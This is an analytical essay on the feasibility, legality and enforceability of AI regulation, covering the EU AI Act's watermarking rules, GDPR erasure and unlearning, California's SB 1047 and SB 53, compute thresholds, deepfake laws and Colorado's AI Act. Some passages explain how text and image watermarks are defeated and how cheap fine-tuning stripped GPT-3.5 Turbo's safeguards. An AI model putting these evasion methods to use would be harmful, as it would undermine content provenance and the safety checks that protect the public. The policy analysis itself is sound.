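The EU softened the wording. The consolidated text of July 2026, as given in the European Commission's *Article 10*, requires data to be "sufficiently representative" and "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete", judged against the system's intended purpose. It also drops the word "prior" from the clause on assessment. The phrase "to the best extent possible" answers the objection that the requirement is impossible, because no one has to do better than the best possible. The text doesn't define an error or specify how much checking a company must pay for before it has done its best,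 so those questions pass to standards bodies, regulators and eventually judges. The Commission's plain-language summary, which sits above the article and has no legal force, still describes the requirement as data "free of errors", so someone who reads only the summary could easily repeat an objection that the legislators have already answered.

### Marking AI-generated content

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires companies to mark AI-generated audio, images, video and text so that software can recognise it. Their methods must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable" as far as technically feasible, with allowances for the type of content, the cost and the state of the art.

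A company can label AI-made content in two main ways. The first is to attach metadata, a digitally signed note in the file stating that AI made the content. The signature exposes tampering, but anyone can remove the note, and plain text has nowhere to put one. The second is to add a watermark, a hidden pattern in the content itself. Bucknall recalled that watermarking had been very popular among policymakers a few years earlier, when it was uncertain whether anyone could build a watermark that resists deliberate removal. He thought this was still partly uncertain in 2025, and he also questioned the purpose of watermarking text that anyone can reword.

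A simple method for watermarking text, published by John Kirchenbauer and colleagues in 2023, shows where the difficulty comes from. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and it usually has several acceptable choices for the next one. The software uses a secret key to sort the possible tokens at random into a "green" half and a "red" half, and nudges the model towards the green ones. Readers don't notice this, but a detector with the key can count the green tokens.

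About half the tokens in human text should be green. Suppose 60% of the tokens in the model's text are green. A text of *T* tokens then has a surplus of 0.1*T* green tokens over what we would expect in human text. The standard deviation of the count in human text is 0.5√*T*, so the surplus is 0.2√*T* standard deviations. For 1,000 tokens that is 6.3, which human text would reach by chance less than once in a billion times. For 200 tokens it is 2.8, which about one human text in 430 would reach. If someone then replaces half of those 200 tokens, the green share falls to about 55% and the surplus to 1.4 standard deviations, which about one human text in 13 would reach.

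Images have more room for a watermark than text does, because a picture contains far more data than a paragraph. Developers can spread a faint signal over the whole picture so that it survives compression or moderate cropping, but deliberate attacks are harder to resist. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025) described two main kinds. An attacker can have a generative model redraw the picture, which keeps the scene but removes the hidden signal, or can search for small changes that make the detector fail. The survey also called for common benchmarks and noted that nobody had comprehensively studied how well watermarks hold up when developers plant them in the random noise from which an image model starts.

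Proofs have not settled whether image watermarks can be removed. *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* (2026) cites the 2024 paper *Invisible image watermarks are provably removable using generative AI*. Both titles can be accurate, because a proof holds only under its assumptions. The 2024 result is about watermarks that barely change the picture, and the 2026 title specifies the attacker's access to the detector. A lawmaker who hears that a watermark is provably secure or provably removable should ask what the proof assumes.

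An attacker with free access to the detector can alter a picture slightly, check it, and repeat until the detector finds nothing. *SynthID-Image* (2025), a paper on Google DeepMind's image watermark, likewise treats the relevance of each threat as dependent on what information is public. Yet the law calls for detectors to be widely available, since a mark that no one can read is useless. In its guidelines on Article 50, the European Commission (2026) would ideally like detection to run on people's own devices, where nobody can limit the number of attempts. Doing better on one legal requirement can therefore make another harder to meet.

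The same guidelines treat technical feasibility and cost separately. A solution is technically feasible if companies can implement it with technology already on the market. The test is objective and does not depend on one company's resources. Covington, a law firm, concluded from the draft that small providers could not call compliance infeasible merely because it was expensive for them. Cost counts mainly where marking would achieve little. For instance, a car's built-in navigation system may use metadata alone if its output can't leave the car.

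The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) is a voluntary code that independent experts drafted. It requires companies that sign it to use both metadata and a watermark, because the drafters accepted that in most cases no single marking technique was good enough. Plain text needs only a watermark, and very short text needs neither. Because text watermarks are less reliable, companies may restrict the detector for them to verified experts such as regulators, journalists and researchers. Forensic detection, which looks for signs of AI in unmarked content, remains a gap, as it was in the 2024 survey. The drafters judged it still too immature to satisfy the law and left it optional.

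Systems new to the market have had to comply since 2 August 2026 and older ones since 2 December, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, as Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act Commission Confirms Transparency Code of Practice as Adequate* (2026) notes. The European Commission's (2026) list of signatories includes Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Their signatures are some evidence that they expect to meet the duties, though the duties require only what is feasible. Until regulators recognise common benchmarks, companies use their own to test how robust their watermarks are, so outsiders will find it hard to tell whether a watermark is good enough.

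The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) took a different approach by requiring providers to put a hidden disclosure in AI-generated images, video and audio that was, to the extent technically feasible, "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove". The Act left out text, where watermarks are weakest. Providers also had to offer users a visible label (Morgan Lewis, *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative*, 2026) and supply a free detection tool. Gonzalez's *California's AI labeling law takes effect, testing compliance with missing detection tools* (2026) reported that detection tools were missing when these duties began in August 2026. Companies had known how to build such tools for years, so technical infeasibility is an unlikely explanation.

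The legislature revised the law within weeks. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) describes the revision, SB 1000, which took effect on 30 September. SB 1000 rewrote the detection and provenance duties and removed the exemption for systems with no more than a million monthly users, so the law now applies to anyone who produces a generative AI system that the public can use in California. Lawmakers who worry about cost usually start with large companies and add small ones later, and California did the same but gave the small ones less than two months.

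### Deleting a person's data from a trained model

Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to have their personal data erased "without undue delay". The EU adopted the regulation in 2016, before large language models existed.

A trained model may hold no separate record of a person, so the sure way to comply is to train a new one without that person's data. The objection is therefore about cost. In *Machine Unlearning* (2021), Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a method that needs less retraining. A developer might divide the data into 20 parts, train a separate model on each part and combine the models' outputs by vote. To delete one record, the developer retrains only the model that used it, which is 5% of the work. But the saving shrinks when many requests arrive together. If 20 people ask at once and their records are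 in random parts, the developer should expect to retrain 64% of the models (1 − 0.95²⁰). With 60 people, it is 95%. Each model also learns from only a twentieth of the data. This makes the method a poor fit for large language models, whose abilities come from training one network on an enormous collection.

Developers can instead adjust the weights of a finished model until it stops producing the unwanted information. This takes much less computation but is unreliable. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), Zhang and colleagues tested methods of this kind that try to preserve the model's other abilities. On average, the models kept 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose. When the researchers rounded the weights to four bits each, a routine way to save memory, the figure rose to 83%. Most of the information had therefore stayed in the model, and a company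 that tested only the full-precision version would have missed it.

Regulators have dealt with this by interpreting existing law. The European Data Protection Board, which represents the EU's privacy authorities, said in December 2024 that whether a model counts as anonymous depends partly on how likely it is that someone could extract personal data from it. It added that an authority could order a company to erase a model it had trained unlawfully. The US Federal Trade Commission had already used this remedy in 2021, when it made the photo-storage company Everalbum delete the face-recognition models it had built from users' pictures. Engineers can easily delete a whole model, but they can't yet cheaply and reliably remove one person's data while keeping the rest of the model, and the law doesn't guarantee that companies can keep it.

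### Shutdown and modified copies in California's SB 1047

In February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the most expensive AI models. It required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". The early definition covered copies and derivative models, and did not clearly exclude those on other people's computers. Researchers objected that nobody can switch off weights that strangers have downloaded. They were right about ordinary published weights, and more research is unlikely to help, because the owner of a computer can keep it offline.

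Wiener sensibly dropped that part of the duty. After amendments in mid-2024, the clause covered only training runs, models and derivatives that the developer controlled. In August the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li still warned in *Fortune* that the bill's "kill switch" would make programmers hesitate to build on open models, for fear that the programs they had downloaded would be deleted. By then the bill no longer required developers to shut down downloaded copies. Her worry made sense under the earlier text, but even a leading expert's objection has to address the current version of a bill.

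The clauses on modified copies were harder to meet, because no reliable method existed for building safeguards that survive further training. Developers had to guard against "critical harms", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, including harms from copies that other people had altered. In 2023, Qi and colleagues removed the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it further on ten harmful examples, for under $0.20. If an outsider can do that through a company's own service, someone who holds the weights can do it at least as easily.

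The legislature softened this duty and defined its limits. Developers had to take "reasonable care", rather than provide "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe, as earlier versions had required. Anyone who spent more than $10 million modifying a model (the bill also set a compute threshold) would become responsible for the result. The original developer would remain responsible for cheaper changes, including changes that cost twenty cents. The courts would have had to decide whether reasonable care allowed a company to publish the weights of a dangerous model at all, and machine learning researchers who confidently predicted the answer were speaking outside their field.

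Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, after companies had written to oppose it. In his veto message, he objected that the bill singled out models by cost and size, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He did not base the veto on infeasibility, so it is not evidence that the shutdown or care duties were unworkable.

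A year later he signed Wiener's successor bill, SB 53, which followed a report by experts he had convened. SB 53 dropped the shutdown capability, the duty of reasonable care and the responsibility for modified copies. It kept whistleblower protection, plans for a public computing cluster and the reporting of serious incidents, though developers have 15 days to report most incidents instead of the 72 hours in SB 1047. It also turned the safety plan into a document that large developers must publish and follow. Developers can meet these duties to write, disclose and report without any new technique. They are also weaker requirements, since a developer can comply by publishing an honest account of weak safeguards.

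SB 53 also dropped SB 1047's yearly outside audits, but California has since partly restored them. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports on laws that the governor's office says set the first American standards for independent AI audits.

### When a duty calls a technique into being

A legislature can also set a duty that no one can meet with the available methods, in the hope that companies will develop new ones. Lawyers call this technology-forcing, and the best-known example is the catalytic converter. In 1970 the US Congress told carmakers to cut emissions of carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel by 90% by the 1975 model year, and nitrogen oxides by 90% a year later. The carmakers said they could not do it in time.

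They were partly right. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) granted a year's delay in 1973, and more delays followed. Cars did not have to meet the full standard for unburnt fuel until 1980 or the one for carbon monoxide until 1981, and Congress relaxed the target for nitrogen oxides. But the deadline did produce the technology. Most new American cars of the 1975 model year had catalytic converters, which almost no earlier cars had, and emissions per car fell steeply.

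Several conditions helped. Congress had set a numerical emissions limit, and the EPA had a standard laboratory test to measure compliance. A company could not sell a model without a certificate, and it faced a penalty of up to $10,000 for each car sold in breach of the law. The basic chemistry was known, and outside suppliers such as Corning and Engelhard stood to profit from showing that converters worked, so the government did not have to rely on the carmakers' word. Lead in petrol ruins a catalyst, so the EPA required larger filling stations to sell unleaded fuel from 1974. A carmaker could get a one-year delay, but only if it showed that it had tried in good faith and that effective technology was not available.

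The EU's marking rules have some of these features, including large fines and independent suppliers of watermarks. But they mostly don't force new technology, because companies need not adopt anything that isn't yet on the market. The main exception is interoperability. The experts who drafted the code acknowledged that standards for making watermark detectors work together did not yet exist, but still set a deadline of 2 February 2027 for a basic version. Interoperability is a good candidate for technology forcing because the obstacle is mostly a lack of coordination between companies, and anyone can check whether one detector can pass a query to another. Resistance to deliberate removal is a much worse candidate because there is no agreed test for it, and people who want to remove watermarks will keep adapting to any new techniques the law produces.

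## Legal drafting: definitions, thresholds and limits on power

A duty that engineers know how to meet can still fail in law, for example because the text covers the wrong companies or the legislature lacked the power to enact it. Drafters learn to look for such faults before an opposing lawyer does. They check whom each definition covers, who has to prove what, which body may fill the gaps, and whether a higher law overrides the text.

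### Whom a law covers and who has to prove it

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), usually known as the Colorado AI Act, shows how a law's scope can depend on its definitions. It required companies to use "reasonable care" to protect people from discrimination by "high-risk" AI systems. A system was high-risk if it made a "consequential decision" or was a "substantial factor" in making one. Consequential decisions were those with a material effect on someone's access to a loan, a job, housing or one of five other things. A substantial factor was any AI output that assisted in the decision and was "capable of altering the outcome". The act exempted spreadsheets and databases unless they were a substantial factor in such a decision. A lender therefore couldn't tell from the software alone whether the act applied, because that also depended on how its loan officers used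 the output.

"Reasonable care" is what lawyers call a standard. A court decides afterwards whether a company did enough, much as it decides whether a driver was careless. A speed limit is a bright-line rule, which drivers know in advance but which catches some safe drivers and misses some dangerous ones. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued in 1992 that rules take more work to write, because someone has to settle the answer beforehand, while standards take more work to apply, because each company and each court has to settle it again. Rules therefore make more sense for things that happen often. On this reasoning, a standard was a poor fit for Colorado's law, since many employers and lenders make the decisions it covers every day.

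The drafters reduced the problem by adding a presumption. If a company had carried out the act's listed duties, such as writing impact assessments, a court would presume that it had used reasonable care, and the attorney general would need evidence to rebut that presumption. This turned much of the standard into a checklist. An engineer reading a statute for its requirements can easily overlook a clause like this, but it may decide the case when there is little evidence.

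### Drawing a line with training compute

Lawmakers who want to regulate the most capable models have mostly started with a rule based on the amount of computation used to train them. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations to train it. The developer then has to assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. President Biden's executive order, since revoked, set its main threshold at 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations". Without the word "integer", a developer could have argued that arithmetic on whole numbers didn't count.

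Anyone can estimate a language model's training compute with a short formula:

*C* = 6 × *N* × *D*

*N* is the number of parameters (mostly the network's weights) and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. When the network makes its prediction for a token, each parameter is used in about one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about twice as much arithmetic as the prediction, so the total is about six operations per parameter per token.

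Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold. Training one with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens, the published figures for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, takes about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold but below the American one. The smaller model would also cross the EU's threshold if its developer trained it on about 24 trillion tokens, so a company that wants to avoid the extra duties can plan to stop training just below the threshold.

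The formula can also mislead people who don't know which numbers to put into it. DeepSeek's V3 model has 671 billion parameters, but it is built from many sub-networks and uses only 37 billion parameters to process any given token. It trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Using the total parameter count gives 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is well over the EU's threshold, but the correct calculation uses only the active parameters and gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴, which is well under. A drafter needs an engineer to point this out, and a statute that sets its threshold in operations handles such models better than one that sets it in parameters.

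A compute threshold is attractive mainly because a developer knows which side of it a model will fall on before training starts. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) adds that fairly authoritative methods for measuring compute exist, and that data center operators may be able to check a developer's figure. Lawyers will also find much less to dispute in a count of operations than in whether a model is "dangerous". The threshold also exempts most of the industry. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) defended it by arguing that only a few companies could carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year.

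The computer scientist Sara Hooker made the best-known case against compute thresholds in 2024. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and pointed to small recent models that outperform much larger older ones.

Two trends make any fixed compute threshold outdated, and they call for opposite corrections. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) puts the doubling time of frontier training compute at about six months. At that rate, the largest training runs grow sixteenfold in two years, and a fixed threshold covers more and more models that are no longer near the frontier, which is a reason to raise it. But better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold if the aim is to catch every model above a certain level of danger. Lawmakers therefore have to decide whether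 to regulate the leading companies or a fixed level of ability, since one threshold can't track both for long.

Developers can also build a model with frontier abilities while staying below a threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on four ways to do this: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing ones, expanding a model the developer already has, or letting the model compute for longer when people use it. The last is a particular problem because the thresholds that *Beyond Training* compares count only the computation used in training. Distillation similarly raises the question of whether the student model's total should include the computation that went into its teacher.

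*The Closing Window* (2026) adds that thresholds may be hard to enforce. A threshold works only if dangerous models need large, monitored clusters of chips and models below the threshold stay harmless. Developers might one day split a training run across many small clusters, each of which the rules permit. Governments could respond by monitoring smaller clusters, but this would make the rules more intrusive. For now, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes, regulators rely on the figures that companies report.

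Researchers still disagree about compute thresholds. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) found that some support them if lawmakers design them well, some would avoid them, and some would combine them with more direct measures of risk. The disagreement is narrower than it looks, though. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* concluded that compute works best as a low-cost first filter for finding companies that may need closer attention. *Beyond Training*, which is mainly about governing the compute models use after training, likewise calls training thresholds a useful "pre-screen". *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) strongly favours thresholds, but proposes that regulators be able to revise them quickly and use test results to set them.

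Critics are right that training compute is a poor measure of danger. This matters a lot if the law bars companies from releasing models above a compute threshold, but much less if it only requires a report or an inspection, since the developer of a harmless model would then only have some extra paperwork. Both rules would miss dangerous models below the threshold, so the law needs another way to cover them.

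The AI Act provides for this by letting a developer above the line try to show that its model is an exception, and by letting the European Commission designate a model below the line on other grounds. As of September 2026, *Beyond Training* still gave the line as 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 clarify what counts towards it, including computation used to generate synthetic training data. They also treat a company that modifies someone else's model as the developer of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the original's training compute. That rule leaves out fine-tuning that takes little compute but can remove a model's safeguards.

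Some lawmakers have added a measure of company size. California's SB 53 applies its heaviest duties only to companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning, and have annual revenue of more than $500 million. Brundage and colleagues describe revenue and spending thresholds as common alternatives to compute thresholds, and warn against tying a law to one use of computation, such as pre-training. A revenue threshold is harder to avoid by changing how a model is trained, but it does not cover small companies with dangerous models.

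### Who can move the line

If a threshold goes out of date, someone needs the legal power to change it. The AI Act lets the Commission do so without a new statute. Such arrangements have become riskier in the United States since the Supreme Court decided *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* in June 2024.

For forty years before that, under a doctrine named after the 1984 *Chevron* case, federal courts had accepted an agency's interpretation of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable. LawAI's *What Might the End of Chevron Deference Mean for AI Governance?* (2024), published shortly before the ruling, gives an example. Congress had let the Department of Energy set efficiency standards for "small electric motors", and the department applied them to motors of up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers argued that anything of 1 horsepower or more wasn't small. The department won because the court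 found the word ambiguous and the department's reading reasonable.

In *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* and told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. A court would now ask whether the best reading of "small" includes a 3-horsepower motor, and the manufacturers would have a better chance of winning. Judges still give weight to an agency's view under an older case, *Skidmore*, but only as far as its reasoning persuades them.

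Suppose Congress passed a law on "frontier models" without defining them, and an agency set the threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP. Under *Chevron*, a developer with a model at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have had to show that this threshold was unreasonable. After *Loper Bright*, the developer could win by persuading the judge that the better reading of "frontier" covers only the few most capable models in the world. The agency's engineers would have to explain their choice well enough to convince a judge with no training in machine learning.

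Drafters can largely avoid this problem by giving the agency explicit discretion. LawAI suggests a law that authorises the Department of Commerce to define "frontier model" using its own judgment. A court would then ask whether the department had stayed within that discretion, rather than whether it had found the best meaning of the phrase. *Loper Bright* itself allows Congress to delegate in this way. The Supreme Court still requires clear authority from Congress for agency decisions of great economic or political significance. A power to define a term also might not include a power to ban the product.

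The ruling does more damage to agencies that rely on old laws. The Federal Trade Commission, for example, could try to write rules on AI-generated advertising under its power to act against "unfair or deceptive" practices, but that wording dates from 1938, and companies now have a better chance of persuading a court that it doesn't cover such rules. Whether this is a loss depends partly on how much one trusts agencies, and LawAI points out that people who want little AI regulation should welcome the change. Either way, a proposal that leaves "the technical details" to a federal agency should now include the statutory wording that gives the agency power over them.

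### California's election-deepfake laws

A statute that conflicts with higher law is invalid, however explicit its wording. In September 2024, California enacted two laws against deceptive AI-generated content about elections. Both failed in federal court, although neither depended on an unsolved technical problem.

AB 2839 applied to people who distributed such content in the 120 days before an election. It let any person sue them for damages, as Fortune (2024) reported. Christopher Kohls, who had parodied a Kamala Harris campaign video using an imitation of her voice, sued on the day the governor signed the law. In *Kohls v. Bonta*, he argued that the law violated his right to free speech and was too vague. The state replied that the law restricted only knowing falsehoods that cause real harm and had a safe harbour for parody.

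To use the safe harbour, Kohls had to label his video as a parody in type at least as large as any other text in it. The label was easy to add with video-editing software, but Judge John Mendez found that it would fill the whole screen and obscure the message the law was supposed to allow. In October 2024 he blocked nearly all of AB 2839, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel". He struck it down the following August because it discriminated by "content, viewpoint, and speaker", as the Daily Journal's *Judge strikes down California deepfake law as unconstitutional* (2025) reports. Under the First Amendment, a law that restricts speech because of its content usually survives only if it serves a compelling purpose and restricts no more speech than necessary.

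AB 2655 required large online platforms to remove deceptive election content within 72 hours of a report, according to the Washington Examiner's *Court sides with Musk, X on California law restricting election-related AI deepfakes*. Platforms already followed a similar procedure for copyright complaints. But Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law, protects platforms from liability for what their users post, and federal law overrides, or preempts, conflicting state law. In August 2025 Mendez ruled that Section 230 preempted all of AB 2655. Courts can sometimes remove an invalid clause and keep the rest, but he found nothing to keep, as Adams (2025) reported in *Musk Wins California Free Speech Court Ruling on Digitally Altered Videos*. Mendez didn't decide whether AB 2655 also violated the First Amendment.

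Ten months before the ruling, Goldman (2024), a specialist, wrote in *Court Enjoins California's Anti-Political Deepfakes Law AB 2839 Because It's Unconstitutional Censorship* that Section 230 should preempt AB 2655. One correct forecast doesn't establish a track record, and Goldman was openly hostile to both laws. But he named the federal statute that would defeat AB 2655, which is much more informative than a general warning that the law might fail in court. The legislature could have sought the same advice before it voted.

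Better technology for detecting deepfakes wouldn't have saved either law. California would also have found it hard to avoid both legal problems, because a duty on platforms conflicts with Section 230 and a duty on the people who make and share videos restricts their speech. A narrower law might do better. The Supreme Court suggested in 2018 that states may prohibit messages meant to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures, so California could try banning deepfakes that give a false polling date. Such a ban wouldn't cover most of the content that worried its legislators.

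California has appealed Mendez's ruling on AB 2655. The two sides filed their main briefs in January and March 2026, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta*. The appeals court could still disagree with Mendez about Section 230, but the challengers have also asked it to strike the law down on free-speech grounds.

### How Colorado replaced "reasonable care"

No court has ruled on whether Colorado's AI Act was constitutional, because the legislature replaced it first. Governor Jared Polis signed the act in May 2024, but he and the technology industry immediately called for changes. Its main duties were due to begin on 1 February 2026. StateScoop reports that lawmakers postponed them until June 2026 in a special session in August 2025, to allow time to revise the act.

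In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the act, and the US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. They argued that the act violated developers' freedom of speech by forcing them to build the state's views on diversity into their products. The Justice Department also argued that the act violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, because it made companies prevent unintentional differences in outcomes between groups while exempting some discrimination meant to increase diversity. That exemption was a short clause in the definition of "algorithmic discrimination". It was presumably meant to protect programs that widen a pool of applicants, but it gave the act's opponents one of their main arguments.

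The attorney general, Phil Weiser, joined xAI and the Justice Department in asking the court to pause the case. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that the resulting order protects companies from penalties for anything they do up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. Legislators then introduced a replacement bill on 1 May and passed it within two weeks, by 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Polis signed it on 14 May.

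The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), drops the duty of reasonable care and the yearly impact assessments. Developers have to give their customers documentation. Companies that use the software have to tell people about it, explain its role within 30 days of an adverse decision, and let them correct wrong data. These duties are mostly rules, and a company can check whether it has met them. A few standards remain, such as the duty to offer "meaningful human review" where "commercially reasonable". Companies can still be liable under existing anti-discrimination law, and a court must then divide the fault between the developer and the company that used its software. The law also voids contract terms that would pass one company's share of that liability to the other.

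The legislature also narrowed the definition. The old act covered an output "capable of altering" a decision, whereas the new one covers an output that "materially influences" it, meaning the output must be more than a trivial factor and must actually affect the outcome. This is harder to prove, because if a manager sees a low score and rejects the applicant, only the manager knows whether the score made a difference. The legislature left it to the attorney general to clarify the term and explicitly allowed him to use presumptions.

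He proposed one in his draft of October 2026. An output would be presumed to have materially influenced a decision if it concerned the person, the decision-maker had reviewed it, and it was consistent with the outcome. The company could rebut this, for instance by showing that the decision-maker had independently reviewed substantial other information. On behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objected in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that this confuses correlation with causation. Suppose a manager decides on 1,000 applicants after seeing their scores, and agrees with the software about 900 of them. The presumption would cover all 900 decisions, even if the manager would have made most of them without the scores.

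The Chamber represents the businesses that would have to comply, but its objection is accurate, if incomplete. A more accurate tool will agree with a good manager more often, which will trigger the presumption more often. But the presumption places the burden on the side that has the evidence. The company can record how its managers reach their decisions, which a rejected applicant has no way of finding out. Since the statute allows presumptions, the Chamber can't argue that the attorney general had no authority to write one. It can argue only that this one strays too far from the requirement that the output affect the outcome.

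Another of Crenshaw's objections is stronger. The draft rules would make companies name the sources of a person's data, and would presume that they know where their suppliers got it. The statute requires companies to disclose sources only to the extent that the developer has given them the necessary information. Presuming that they know more is hard to reconcile with that limit. *Loper Bright* concerns federal agencies, so it doesn't apply here, but a Colorado court could still find that the rule goes beyond the statute.

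Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, noted on 20 November that the 2024 act had never taken effect and that its replacement was due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The attorney general must adopt rules by the same date. It is less clear when companies will first face penalties. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, reports that the pause in enforcement also covers the replacement, and that xAI has 28 days after the rulemaking to request an injunction. The case may not get that far, because the legislature removed many of the provisions xAI had challenged, as EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* points out. Until 2030, even after the pause ends, the attorney general will generally have to give a company 60 days to correct a violation before suing, if he thinks it can be corrected.

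## Regulatory experience and knowledge of institutions

American law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to post their results in a public federal database. Posting results is technically easy, and Congress clearly had the power to require it. But *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence et al., 2024) reports that almost 55% of the trials in one sample had broken the rule. Officials could have fined the sponsors thousands of dollars a day but had avoided doing so.

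A rule is administrable if a named body can apply and enforce it with the staff, powers and budget it has. A rule is technically feasible if companies can do what it asks, and legally valid if courts will uphold it. A rule can meet both of these conditions and still have nobody able or willing to apply and enforce it.

Judging whether a proposal can be administered takes both regulatory experience and knowledge of institutions, and a person can easily have one without the other. Someone who has run inspections knows that inspectors disagree. In one experiment, food-safety inspectors who observed identical conditions disagreed 60% of the time about whether to cite a major violation, though training and peer review later made them more consistent. An experienced regulator would therefore set aside money for training before promising uniform AI audits.

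Institutional knowledge is about particular bodies, so a veteran regulator from another field, such as food inspection, may lack it. For example, several bills would put the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in charge of AI audits, and it has long experience of investigating companies. But Guha and colleagues point out that Congress once let the FTC's funding lapse after a fight over advertising to children, and may hesitate to give it more power.

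### What four regulatory tools assume about agencies

Guha and colleagues, eleven lawyers and computer scientists mostly at Stanford, examined the four tools that American AI proposals rely on most: disclosure to the public, registration with the government, licensing and auditing. Their article criticizes registration, although one of the eleven, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, had called for a national registry of large models in 2023. It also recommends exploring a system of outside audits with oversight, which three others in the group had proposed in 2022.

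Disclosure rules take more work than they appear to. Companies produce the information, but someone must read it, act on it and catch false statements. This happens fairly well with company accounts, because analysts use the filings to value shares and shareholders can sue over misstatements. It happens less well with food labels. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave up random sampling of foods, and in 1994 congressional auditors concluded that the accuracy of about 500,000 labels would depend largely on the food industry.

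Governments also struggle to disclose their own use of AI. A 2020 executive order required federal agencies to publish inventories of the AI they use. At most half of the agencies that demonstrably used AI published one, and the border agency initially omitted its face-scanning system. If agencies can't agree on which of their own programs count as AI, they will find it hard to police companies' answers to the same question.

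Registration depends on an agency being able to identify which models must be registered and understand what developers submit. Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, hosted more than 120,000 models when Guha and colleagues wrote and now hosts more than two million. If 1% of two million models had to be registered and an official spent one day on each, the work would take about 90 officials a full year, not counting time to check whether the submissions were true. A high threshold for registration would reduce the work to a handful of companies.

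Registration also gives each model a fixed identity, which is a less obvious benefit. If two hospitals report similar failures, an agency needs to know whether they were using the same system. This is one reason Guha and colleagues favour collecting reports of harmful incidents, much as the FDA does for drugs.

Auditors need a clear standard to check against and the freedom to report bad results. Under New York City's law on hiring software, they had neither at first. The law required yearly bias audits from January 2023, but the city delayed enforcement twice while it worked out what an audit should measure. The early record of private audits was also poor. HireVue, which sells hiring software, publicised an audit whose scope it appears to have severely limited, and let people read the report only after they signed a non-disclosure agreement. Another vendor, Pymetrics, framed the questions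 its auditors asked, and then lobbied for the New York law.

Later evidence from New York supports these doubts. In 2024 Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audit reports on the websites of only 18. They couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because an employer needs no audit if it decides that its software doesn't "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

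All four tools need staff. Guha and colleagues report that fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs went into government in 2022. In 2023 the Justice Department listed one attorney in its program on civil rights and AI, though it had asked for 24 full-time staff. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau planned to hire 25 technologists, but since 2025 the Trump administration has tried to cut most of the bureau's workforce. A proposal that relies on an agency's staffing plan should give the date someone last checked that plan.

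Guha and colleagues advise against creating a single new AI agency, which some people propose as an answer to the shortage. At least eight federal bodies already regulate AI in products such as medical devices, cars and loans, so a new agency would have to absorb their powers or coordinate with all of them. It would also have to hire from the same small pool of candidates.

Most of the evidence Guha and colleagues use comes from other fields and leans towards failures, which weakens their case. Imperfect enforcement can still do a lot of good. Around 45% of the sampled trials complied, and they cite evidence that registration reduced misreporting by hedge funds. They have shown that an AI rule needs a budget and an enforcer, but this falls far short of showing that no rule would be worth having.

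### An "FDA for AI"

Licensing is the most demanding of the four tools, and its supporters usually compare it to drug approval. The lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed "An FDA for Algorithms" in 2017, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for AI licensing in Senate testimony in 2023.

A company with a new drug needs the FDA's permission to test it on people. It usually runs three phases of trials, each larger than the last, and sends the results to the agency. Reviewers there decide whether the drug is safe and effective for a stated use. The company can't sell the drug until the FDA approves it, and has to report harmful side effects afterwards.

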